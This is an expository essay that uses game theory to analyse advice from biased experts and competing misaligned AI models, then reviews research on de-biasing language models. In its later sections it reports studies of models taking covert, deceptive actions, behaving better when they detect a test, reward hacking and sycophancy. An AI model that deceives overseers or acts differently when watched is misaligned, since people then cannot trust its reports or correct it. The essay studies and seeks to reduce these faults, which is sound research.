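| 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0004 |
| 1/5 | 0.0608 | 0.0053 |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0104 |
| 1/3 | 0.0833 | 0.0247 |
| 2/5 | 0.0833 | 0.0427 |
| 1/2 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

An expert whose bias is between 1/4 and 1/2 could tell the decision maker nothing alone, but he becomes useful once an expert with the opposite bias has spoken first. For instance, an engineer who wants 4 million extra then lets the official learn every cost up to 4 million.

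The auditor's bias does not appear in the formula. Whenever he understates the cost, the engineer raises the budget to at least what the engineer wants. Anyone who would like to spend less than the true cost dislikes that outcome, whether he would like to spend slightly less or nothing at all. Only the engineer, who does the checking, needs to have preferences reasonably close to the official's.

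### How believable the rule is

Under this rule the official always approves a figure that one of the experts has given her, and she reacts naturally to small disagreements. If the auditor says 6 million and the engineer says 6.6 million, she approves 6 million. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for simultaneous reports, she had to approve something like 8 million after hearing the same two figures, though neither man had suggested it.

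Her reaction to large disagreements is harder to defend. Suppose the auditor says 4.5 million and the engineer replies with 6.5 million. The official is supposed to approve 6.5 million, which is right only if she thinks the repair costs that much. But as the example above showed, the engineer gives this reply when the true cost is 5 million, and he would give it at any cost between 4.5 and 5.5 million. An official who thought this through would approve about 5 million. The arrangement would then fail, because whenever the auditor honestly reported 4.5 million, the engineer could object and raise the budget by half a million, towards what he wants.

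She may believe the engineer anyway, because he never objects in equilibrium, so equilibrium doesn't restrict what she believes if he does. The same was true when simultaneous reports disagreed. Krishna and Morgan suggest thinking of the decision maker as choosing a language. She announces what each pair of messages will mean, and the announcement has to be consistent with what the experts then do in equilibrium. This explains how the parties might come to understand the rule in the same way, but it doesn't give the official a reason to keep to the rule after the auditor has lied.

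So the figure of 0.0004 comes from a rule that the official would be tempted to abandon in the cases it is meant to deter. The equilibrium with three ranges and a loss of 0.016 is easier for her to follow, because the budgets she approves are the correct responses to answers she expects to hear.

### Who should speak last

The loss depends only on the second speaker's bias, so the expert whose preferences are closer to the official's should speak last. The order can matter a great deal. Suppose the auditor, who wants 1 million less, is paired with an engineer who wants 4 million more. If the engineer speaks last, the official learns the exact cost only when it is 4 million or less, and her loss is 0.0247, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.9 million. If the auditor speaks last, she learns the exact cost unless it is below 2 million, and her loss falls to 0.0004, a typical error of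 0.24 million.

The effect of speaking order is clearest when one of the two experts is an extremist, with a bias of at least 1/2 in either direction. Krishna and Morgan's example pairs a bias of −1/2 with one of 1/3. When the extremist speaks first, the semi-revealing equilibrium still exists, and all three parties prefer it to consulting either expert alone. When he speaks last, the only monotonic equilibrium is babbling.

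Suppose the extremist is an engineer who always wants 6 million extra and speaks after the auditor. If the auditor honestly reports 4 million, the engineer wants 10 million, and any budget between 4 and 12 million is closer to that than 4 million is. The official could remove his reason to object only by rejecting every reply below 16 million, which is more than she can approve. Any reply she was willing to accept would tempt him to overturn honest reports, so she cannot use him as a check. The auditor then behaves as if he were the only adviser. The official can still learn something from him if his bias is below 1/4 in size, but in Krishna and Morgan's example it is 1/3, so she learns nothing.

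Two extremists are useless in either order, because the one who speaks last cannot check the first, and the first cannot say anything credible when nobody checks him. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after the American television programme *Crossfire*, which set committed partisans of the left and right against each other. They add that their conclusions about opposed experts still hold when non-monotonic equilibria are included.

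The table shows that this failure sets in gradually. At a bias of 2/5 the official still learns a fifth of the scale exactly, and her loss is about half of what it would be without advice. An official who can choose only among very biased people therefore gains a good deal by finding one opposed adviser somewhat less extreme than the rest and having him speak last. Krishna and Morgan expect the construction to work for larger panels, provided the least biased member does not speak first, but they leave open whether more experts would let the official learn more.

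In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li studied a related example in which two perfectly informed experts each know their own bias, but the decision maker knows neither bias. Consulting both experts was better than consulting one, and simultaneous advice conveyed information more efficiently than advice in turn. Advice in turn did better than a hierarchy in which the second expert could only pass on or block the first expert's message.

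### Letting the first expert reply

When the auditor and then the engineer each advise once, the official fails to learn the highest costs because there are no higher figures the engineer could use to object. There are many lower figures, which the auditor could use to check a figure named by the engineer. In the published article, Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate that allows rebuttal can make full revelation an equilibrium again when biases are opposed.

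In the bridge example, three statements are enough. The auditor speaks first and either names a cost of up to 10 million or says the cost is higher. If he names a cost, the engineer may object under the rule already described. If he says the cost is higher, the engineer names the exact figure and the auditor may rebut it. The official follows the rebuttal only if it is at least 2 million below the engineer's figure.

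Suppose the repair costs 11 million and the auditor has said that it costs more than 10 million. If the engineer honestly says 11 million, the auditor's best available rebuttal is 9 million. He wants 10 million, and both figures miss that by 1 million, so he lets the engineer's figure stand. If the engineer says 11.5 million, the auditor rebuts with 9.5 million, and the engineer, who wanted 12 million, gets 1.5 million less than by telling the truth.

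The auditor also has no reason to misdirect the debate at the start. If the cost is 11 million and he claims it is 9 million, the engineer objects and gets the 12 million he wants. If the cost is 5 million and the auditor claims it is above 10 million, the engineer can still name 5 million and be safe from rebuttal, so the budget will not fall below the true cost. The official learns the exact cost in every case, and her loss is zero.

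This works only if, at every possible cost, at least one expert has room to check the other. The engineer has room if the scale extends above the true cost by at least twice his bias, and the auditor has room if it extends below the true cost by at least twice his. An expert without that room is called extreme at that cost. An extreme engineer would rather have the highest budget on the scale than the correct one, and an extreme auditor would rather have the lowest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts are never both extreme as long as the sizes of their biases add up to at most 1/2. The same limit applies when they report simultaneously. With biases of 3.6 million in each direction, neither expert has enough room when the repair costs between 4.8 and 7.2 million, so the procedure fails for those costs.

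A rebuttal also makes the order of speaking less important. The engineer who wants 4 million extra and the auditor who wants 1 million less have biases that sum to 5/12. In a single round, the official would have to hear the auditor last to learn the exact cost. With a rebuttal, she can learn it even if the engineer speaks last, because the auditor can check wherever the engineer lacks the room to.

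## Competition among differently misaligned AI models

The experts in the bridge example decide what to say after they learn the state. A company that offers an AI model instead trains it, fixes its weights and releases it before people bring their questions. Any slant the company gives the model is therefore in place before anyone knows which cases will come up, and people can try the model out before they rely on it.

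This is commitment in the economists' sense. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) introduced the standard model of it. The expert publicly fixes a rule for which message he will send in each state. The decision maker hears the message, uses the rule to infer what she can about the state, and acts.

### What commitment changes

In the bridge example, commitment alone solves the official's problem. It lets the engineer make an enforceable pledge of honesty, which he would gladly have signed before inspecting the bridge. Whatever rule he commits to, his expected loss equals hers plus b², so the size of his bias doesn't matter. Even two extremists who would tell the official nothing if they spoke in turn without commitment would each tell her everything with it.

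Babbling is also harder to sustain. If the official can see the engineer's rule, the engineer can give her a reason to listen by choosing an informative rule. An uninformative equilibrium then survives only if no expert would gain from telling her more.

That can still happen because squared losses are unusually favourable: under them, the engineer dislikes random errors in the budget as much as the official does. An expert who wants one particular action as often as possible has much less reason to be informative. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single committed AI of this kind. The decision maker tries to guess as many yes-or-no facts correctly as she can, while the AI's objective is to have her guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent of one another, the AI's best rule leaves her no better off than without advice.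 If the facts are related, she may gain, but her score never rises by more than half, and in the best example the paper constructs it rises by about 26 percent.

Adding a second committed expert with the opposite aim may not help either. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the main study of opposed AI advisers under commitment, shows this with a courtroom example. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is convicted, and 0 for any acquittal. The defence attorney gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted, and 0 for any conviction. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, and each chooses his rule as if the judge would hear nobody else.

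The prosecutor then says nothing, because a judge who knows only the odds of guilt will convict. The defence attorney describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant he describes as innocent is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and this judge acquits when the odds are even. Her expected payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 under perfect information. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

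### Biases that cancel on average

The prosecutor and the defence attorney serve the judge poorly because each ignores the other. Collina and colleagues ask what happens when the companies behind several AI models know about each other and choose their rules accordingly.

The leading example is a doctor who consults medical AI models built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to get a good treatment, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose each company values a prescription of its own drug at a bonus, g, on top of the patient's benefit. Whatever the doctor prescribes, exactly one company collects the bonus. If all k companies take part, the average of their utilities is therefore the doctor's own utility plus the constant g/k. This average is well aligned with the doctor even though no single model is.

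The general condition allows unequal weights and some error. Write u for the decision maker's utility and Uᵢ for that of provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and summing to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(y, θ) + … + wₖUₖ(y, θ) + c − u(y, θ)| ≤ ε

for every action y and every state θ. Collina and colleagues call this approximate market alignment. The decision maker does not have to know the weights, which only need to exist.

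Opposing biases in the bridge example satisfy the condition exactly. For an engineer and an auditor with biases of +b and −b, the average loss is

½(y − θ − b)² + ½(y − θ + b)² = (y − θ)² + b²,

which is the official's loss plus a constant. If the biases differ in size, the less biased expert gets more weight. For an engineer who wants 4 million extra and an auditor who wants 1 million less, weights of 1/5 and 4/5 do it.

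Biases in the same direction never satisfy the condition exactly. The engineer wants 1 million extra and the contractor wants 5 million extra, so any weighted average of their loss functions is lowest at an amount at least 1 million too high. The closest average gives the engineer all the weight, and it differs from the official's loss function by up to 1/6. By the next theorem, this guarantees only that her loss will be at most 1/3, which is no help because her loss without any advice is 1/12. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and under commitment the engineer and the contractor would both still tell her everything.

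Biases might also cancel by accident. Suppose every developer tries to match the decision maker's utility, but training is imprecise and each model's utility is off in a random direction. Collina and colleagues show that the simple average of enough such models' utilities comes close to the decision maker's. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten possible states, the average of about 415 models would be within 0.1 of the target for every combination of action and state, with 95 percent probability. The errors must be independent, so errors shared through common training would not average out.

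### Why every equilibrium serves the decision maker

Under this condition, the main theorem guarantees that the decision maker's expected utility in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. The theorem assumes that one provider could choose to have its model give her enough information to identify her best action.

The proof asks what a provider could gain by switching to a model that tells her everything. Suppose she is doing badly in some equilibrium. If any one provider made the switch, she would learn her best action and take it, and she would take the same action whichever provider had made the switch. So all the providers can compare their present payoffs with their payoffs in the same alternative outcome. In equilibrium none of them prefers that alternative, so a weighted average of their payoffs can't be higher there either. But that weighted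 average follows the decision maker's own utility, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. If V is her utility in equilibrium and V* is what a perfectly aligned model would give her, this means

V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε,

and therefore V ≥ V* − 2ε. If she were doing worse than that, at least one provider would gain by telling her everything.

In the courtroom, the judge's payoff is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, so the lawyers' biases cancel in the required way. When the lawyers ignore each other, the prosecutor expects 2/3 and the defence attorney expects 1, which add up to the judge's 5/3. If the judge knew everything, the prosecutor would expect 4/3 and the defence attorney 2/3, for a total of 2. Disclosing the facts would therefore double the prosecutor's payoff, and the defence attorney would lose by it but could not stop it. The lawyers cannot go on ignoring each other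 once the prosecutor understands what his opponent is doing.

An equilibrium in which the decision maker learns everything exists if at least two providers can tell her everything, because when two of them do, neither can reduce what she learns by withholding information alone. By the theorem, every other equilibrium is nearly as good for her. This is stronger than the results for simultaneous cheap talk, where full revelation was one of several equilibria and babbling was always another.

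The result depends on all the models having the same information. If only the auditor had inspected the bridge's foundations, the engineer could not threaten to reveal what the auditor was hiding. The decision maker may have private information, and the conversation may run over several rounds, as with a chatbot.

### Choosing a single model

Collina and colleagues give two further results for cases where even a perfectly aligned model could not tell the decision maker everything, for instance because the conversation has to be short.

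In the best-AI selection game, the providers release their models, and the decision maker works out how much each would help her on average and uses only the best one. She might be an employer who signs a contract with one company after a trial period. The providers still care only about what she does, so a drug company gains nothing from having its model chosen unless that changes the prescriptions. If she is doing badly, any provider could get its model chosen by offering the rule a perfectly aligned model would use, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider did so. By the same argument as before, she comes within 2ε of what the best possible model could give her under the same limits on conversation. This result requires no further assumptions about how much a model can convey.

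The other result uses all the models but has the decision maker behave more simply. In every round she honestly reports how good each action looks to her, and at the end she chooses better-looking actions with higher probability instead of always taking the one that looks best. This prevents a tiny difference in what she has learned from flipping her decision. The result also requires that her information and the models' information overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less valuable. The bound is very loose. With two possible actions, it takes about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee with 90 percent probability that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. The selection game is much closer to something a firm could do.

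### Earlier work on competing persuaders

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked more generally whether competition among committed experts brings out more information. In slides for a talk of the same title, they point to media ownership rules, First Amendment law and adversarial courts as institutions that rest on the belief that it does. They found that the effect is ambiguous in general, but identified a condition on the signals available to each expert that is necessary and sufficient for competition to reveal at least as much as collusion would, whatever the experts want. The companion article, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), lets each expert choose any signal, including one correlated with the others' signals. In that setting, more competition tends to reveal more information. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*,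 however, describes communication games in which more experts can harm the person they advise.

Collina and colleagues' main condition concerns what the experts want, while Gentzkow and Kamenica's concerns what the experts can say. The two approaches lead to the same result in the drug example. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint payoff, their bonuses would cancel out and they would want the doctor fully informed, so "at least as informative as collusion" would mean full information. If every company sold the same drug, both collusion and an average of the companies' utilities would be poor standards.

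Two other articles study games similar to the selection game. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), a decision maker also picks one of several committed experts. She gets the whole benefit of their information in every equilibrium if the experts are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. According to Collina and colleagues, that result requires some chance that each expert is perfectly aligned with her, while their own result does not. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models experts who compete to have their own proposals accepted. Each expert discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and discloses everything in the limit.

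In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one committed sender with two whose interests were opposed and who revealed information in turn. Adding the second sender increased the amount of information revealed and the receiver's payoff, but receivers got less than the full information that the theory predicts.

### Do the biases of real models cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested the averaging condition on three datasets. The first was ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 of these from wrong to right as an everyday person with common sense, and treated its scores as the decision maker's utility. Then they had GPT-4.1 rephrase the instruction in 100 ways and collected scores from each of the 100 resulting personas. The second was MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Here the decision maker's utility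 was the average human rating, and the models were 100 rephrasings of an instruction to answer as a typical film-goer.

With all 100 personas, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent below that of the best single persona on ETHICS, and about 75 percent below on MovieLens. When the weights had to sum to 1, as the condition requires, the reductions were about 52 and 71 percent. Collina and colleagues fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the errors on the rest. The results were similar when the personas started from six quite different instructions, such as those for a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

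Simple averaging did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single persona. This is evidence against models missing their target in independent random directions, since averaging should then have worked well. The personas seem to have shared some of their bias, and the good combinations relied on a minority of them, about 18 of the 100 on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens.

The third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and the answer patterns of nine language models. Each decision maker was a real respondent. On a range of topics, a weighted combination of models matched people's answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved with more models.

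The ETHICS, MovieLens and OpinionQA tests measure whether preferences can be averaged in the required way. Nobody trained the personas in these tests to steer a decision maker, and none of them gave strategic advice. The reported errors are also averages, while ε in the theorem is the largest error over all actions and states, so the true ε could be considerably larger than these results suggest.

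Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of the selection game in which each provider sends one message. They used three small tables of utilities, two invented and one based on MovieLens, each with five or six providers. Every simulated provider starts with the rule that would be best for it if it were alone. Providers that the decision maker has not chosen then take turns offering rules that she would like better and that would also benefit them, until no provider can improve. She never ended up below the theoretical bound. In a few cases the worst equilibrium was exactly at the bound, but usually she did better, and she gained significantly from adding a second provider in most cases. Because the simulated providers were defined by utility tables and knew each other's aims perfectly, the results are better evidence for the theorem than for how actual companies would behave.

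### How far the assumptions stretch

Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised. It requires the providers to find an equilibrium of a very complicated game. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that even in simpler games of this kind, a provider's best reply to its rivals can be computationally hard to find, and designed neural networks to look for approximate equilibria. The analysis also requires the decision maker to draw the right conclusions from everything she hears and use every model as well as possible.

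The doctor also has to know each model's rule, which she can't learn just from the weights being fixed. She can compare a model's past advice with how her patients fared, but a slant that shows up in only one case in a thousand would be hard to find this way. The proof depends on her recognising an honest model when one appears, because otherwise a provider gains little by offering one.

Commitment may weaken. Collina and colleagues note that AI models with more memory, which change over time, may call for cheap-talk models instead. In the bridge example, the engineer would again want to break his pledge after the inspection, and the results for simultaneous and sequential advice would apply. Verification could partly replace commitment. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same as with commitment if an expert publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides how much of it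 to reveal in messages that the decision maker can verify.

### One policy for many users

The theorem covers a single decision maker, or many who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) extends the selection game to many users with different aims. It also allows providers to have different information. The benchmark is then a perfectly aligned model that knows only what all the relevant providers know.

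The result depends on whether a provider can give different users different models. Suppose it can, the biases affecting each user cancel in much the same way as before, and each provider's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Then every user does nearly as well as the benchmark in every equilibrium. A provider can win over a badly served user by offering that user a better model, without changing what anyone else hears.

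If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, as with open weights or anonymous access, there can again be an equilibrium in which users get no useful information. Suppose there are 20 equally likely states and two users. Each user gets 1 for matching her action to the state and 0.1 for taking a safe option. Without advice, both take the safe option, since a guess yields only 0.05 on average. The first provider gets 1/3 if the first user matches the state and 2/3 if the second user takes the safe option. The second provider gets the same amounts with the users swapped.

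If both providers say nothing, each gets 2/3. A provider that disclosed everything would get only 1/3, because the user it wants to keep uninformed would learn the state too. So both stay silent, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalised models, the first provider would inform only the first user, and the second provider would inform only the second user. Full disclosure is an equilibrium even with a single public model, because neither provider can undo the other's disclosure, but the providers may not reach it.

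Collina and colleagues restore the guarantee for public models with a stronger condition. Some group of providers must have utilities that are weighted sums of the users' utilities, and every user must have positive weight in at least one of these sums. If these providers can disclose everything, every user does well in every equilibrium. The stronger condition loses much of the original result's appeal, because such providers want only what benefits their users, though they may care about some users more than others.

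They checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. The error was about 30 to 40 percent larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. The guarantee under the stronger condition also gets worse when every provider gives little weight to the same group. With a single model, the factor that multiplies the error for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models cut this factor by orders of magnitude.

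New users can also make a public model less useful to existing users. In another of the paper's examples, a single provider discloses everything to a single user, who gets a payoff of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. The public model that is best for the provider now reveals nothing, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

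## The case for de-biasing one expert

Opposed experts help the official only if she responds to them correctly, even when that means approving a budget neither of them named or following a reply she has reason to doubt. If she had one engineer who wanted to spend exactly what the repair needs, she could just ask him for the cost and approve it.

Partial de-biasing would also help her, because the loss from consulting a lone expert falls roughly in proportion to his bias. The gain is larger for an official who doesn't reason strategically and pays whatever the engineer asks for. She loses b², so halving the bias removes three quarters of her loss. Many people who ask a chatbot a question are probably in her position, since they mostly accept the answer as given.

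De-biasing also helps when the expert acts instead of advising, because it changes what he prefers to do. AI systems now edit files, send messages and run code, and the person in charge may look at the result only afterwards. An expert who can act without approval takes the action he prefers, and a second expert cannot correct it unless someone delays the action long enough to hear him.

Cost also favors de-biasing. The official has to pay the auditor for every bridge, but a developer only has to train a bias out of a model once, and the change applies to every copy of the model and every later question. The case for de-biasing depends on developers being able to reduce a bias without doing much damage elsewhere, and recent experiments have had mixed results.

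### How training changes a bias

Developers commonly train a language model using comparisons in which people, or another AI model, choose between two answers. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A bias in the choices can therefore pass into the language model. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result that such training can amplify a bias in the preference data.

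One way to de-bias a model is to change what its training rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests auditing the preference data for sycophancy and reweighting the data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewards answers that better match a set of written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

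A developer can also write a specification of how the model should behave and train the model to reason about that specification before acting. Or it can fine-tune a finished model, training it briefly on examples of the situation that brings out the bias, paired with better answers. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for researchers outside the large companies, and most of the before-and-after evidence comes from it.

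### Political slant

Of the biases that developers measure, political slant is the most like the engineer's, because it has a direction. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (best) to 1, looking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than the earlier GPT-4o and o3, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 and 0.138. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias.

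A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposite political sides, and a model does well if it helps equally with both requests. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94 percent, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and Grok 4 at 96. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 66.

These figures describe finished products, so they are weak evidence about what de-biasing achieves. OpenAI compared successive generations of models, which differ in much more than their political training. Anthropic compared rival models, some of which ran with a system prompt (instructions the model reads before each conversation), and notes that such prompts can appreciably change the results. Neither company says whether political training weakened its models' other abilities. Anthropic reports that its two models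 refused only 3 and 5 percent of the requests, so they did not get their scores by declining to answer.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) compares a model before and after de-biasing. A3 is an AI agent that generates many variations on one example of unwanted behaviour and fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these, harmless counterparts and general training data. It then adjusts the mixture based on the results. On an outside test of political neutrality, the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 45.7 to 70.4 percent. Its scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, changed by no more than the margin of error. The harmless counterparts included factual and apolitical questions that the model had to answer without hedging, which discouraged it from becoming neutral about everything.

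### Sycophancy

Sycophancy has no fixed direction. A sycophantic engineer would give a high cost estimate to an official who expected a large bill and a low one to an official who expected a small bill. It is therefore hard to say which expert would have the opposite bias, which makes de-biasing more attractive.

To reduce sycophancy, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a remark in which the user favours a wrong option and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and how it scored on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the question contained no suggestion.

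| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 → 61.7 | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0 | 76.9 → 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 90.3 → 89.1 |

The four open Gemma models improved by 10 to 13 points with no visible downside. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, had less room to improve and lost about a point on MMLU.

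Other training data gave much worse results. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from an older, weaker model, its MMLU score fell from 90.3 to 66.4 and it became more sycophantic. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, was the best method on the smallest Gemma model, but on Gemini it reduced the rate of avoiding wrong suggestions from 86 to 73 percent. A developer who applies a respectable method in good faith can therefore make an adviser more biased.

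A3 reduced Qwen's sycophancy on an outside test from 68 to 42 percent. On new questions that A3 generated, the failure rate after training was 5.3 percent, so the fix worked far better on the kind of question A3 had generated than on the outside test. Llama-3.1-8B was harder to fix. Fine-tuning it on a random mixture, with the settings that worked for Qwen, cut its MMLU-Pro score from 46 to 12 percent. To prevent this, A3 had to fill 85 percent of the training mixture with general material, and sycophantic failures then fell by little more than 2 points.

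### Models that act

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports joint work with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. It studies covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The engineer in the bridge example also withholds information, but the models in this study were carrying out tasks as well as reporting on them.

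OpenAI and Apollo wrote a short specification that forbids covert action and strategic deception. Under it, the model should share its reasoning, report violations, and stop and consult a human if it cannot comply. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read the specification and reason about it before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments that different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

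The models may have behaved better partly because they noticed they were being tested. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common, and inserting such remarks made them rarer. The training itself had made the models more likely to notice tests. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods and says it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

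OpenAI describes only one side effect, the increase in test awareness, which it says ordinary training for ability also causes. It gives no figures for any loss in other skills.

### Letting AI agents look for the fix

In the experiments so far, results depend heavily on the choice of data and settings, and finding good ones takes researchers a lot of time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to do the search. For each of ten faults, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared their results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

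Chen and colleagues measured how much the best method narrowed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), 82 percent for deception, 60 percent for social bias and 26 percent for sycophancy, the lowest of the ten faults. For every fault, the best method also raised scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. On nearly every fault, the trained models also did better in audits where another AI system invented new scenarios and kept up the pressure over several turns.

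Each agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost less than 1,000 dollars, not counting the processors used for training. Experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, though, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

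Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared the training data. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is the best evidence that de-biasing a frontier model can take little time and data, although it covers only the ten audited faults.

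### Biases that nobody measured

If the official checks the engineer's concrete estimates and rewards him for accuracy, the engineer may stop padding those but keep padding his steel estimates. Similarly, training can be expected to remove a model's bias only in the kinds of cases somebody tested, or in cases similar enough for the change to carry over.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it more likely to refuse harmful requests. The experiment trained models to be substantially more or less sycophantic, then tested them on 296 clearly harmful requests. The less sycophantic models were not consistently more likely to refuse.

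Varied testing is the usual answer, and it works up to a point. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents that optimised for only one test found a fix that did not generalise, while those that had to pass three to five different tests found fixes that did. But the researchers accept that the agents have nothing to work on where no test exists, as with faults that are new or too rare to have been noticed.

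Some training can also entrench a bias. Irpan and colleagues' method teaches a model to ignore the user's hint and answer as it would have without one, which doesn't help if that answer is already biased. For example, an engineer who adds 1 million to every estimate, whoever asks, is consistent but still biased. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that reward consistency, including two that Irpan and colleagues used, on open models deliberately given various faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking. But on models trained to confirm users' wrong arithmetic, every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method.

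Some of these methods generate several answers and train the model on whichever one scores highest by some measure, such as the model's own confidence. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases a fault if higher-scoring answers tend to show more of it, and reduces it if they tend to show less. A developer can check which applies before training. However, their experiments suggest that much of the overall effect came from training the model on its own output, regardless of which answers were selected, so the check would not catch every problem.

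A hidden bias is harder to deal with. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the bias. OpenAI and Apollo could study this behaviour because they could read the models' reasoning, and OpenAI urges developers to keep that reasoning readable.

### An adviser that stops listening

Training can also overshoot, turning an adviser who gives in to every objection into one who ignores good objections. An engineer who refused to look at a new survey of the foundations would serve the official badly.

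*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both faults in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with real evidence for the right answer. Before any extra training, the models gave up correct answers under pressure alone in 17 to 74 percent of cases on average, and corrected wrong answers in response to evidence in 54 to 64 percent.

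Ma and colleagues then trained the models to hold firm. Three of the four models yielded less on all four question sets. But on three of the four sets, each of these models also became worse at using evidence in at least one of the two forms tested. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding on a fact-checking task fell by 33 points, and the rate at which it corrected its mistakes fell by about 50 points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had yielded least before the training and yielded more on every set afterward.

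Training for both goals together worked better. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 47 points less often and also used evidence better. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities did not improve together. Ma and colleagues found that the same internal components largely drive both kinds of answer change, which would explain why training has trouble separating them.

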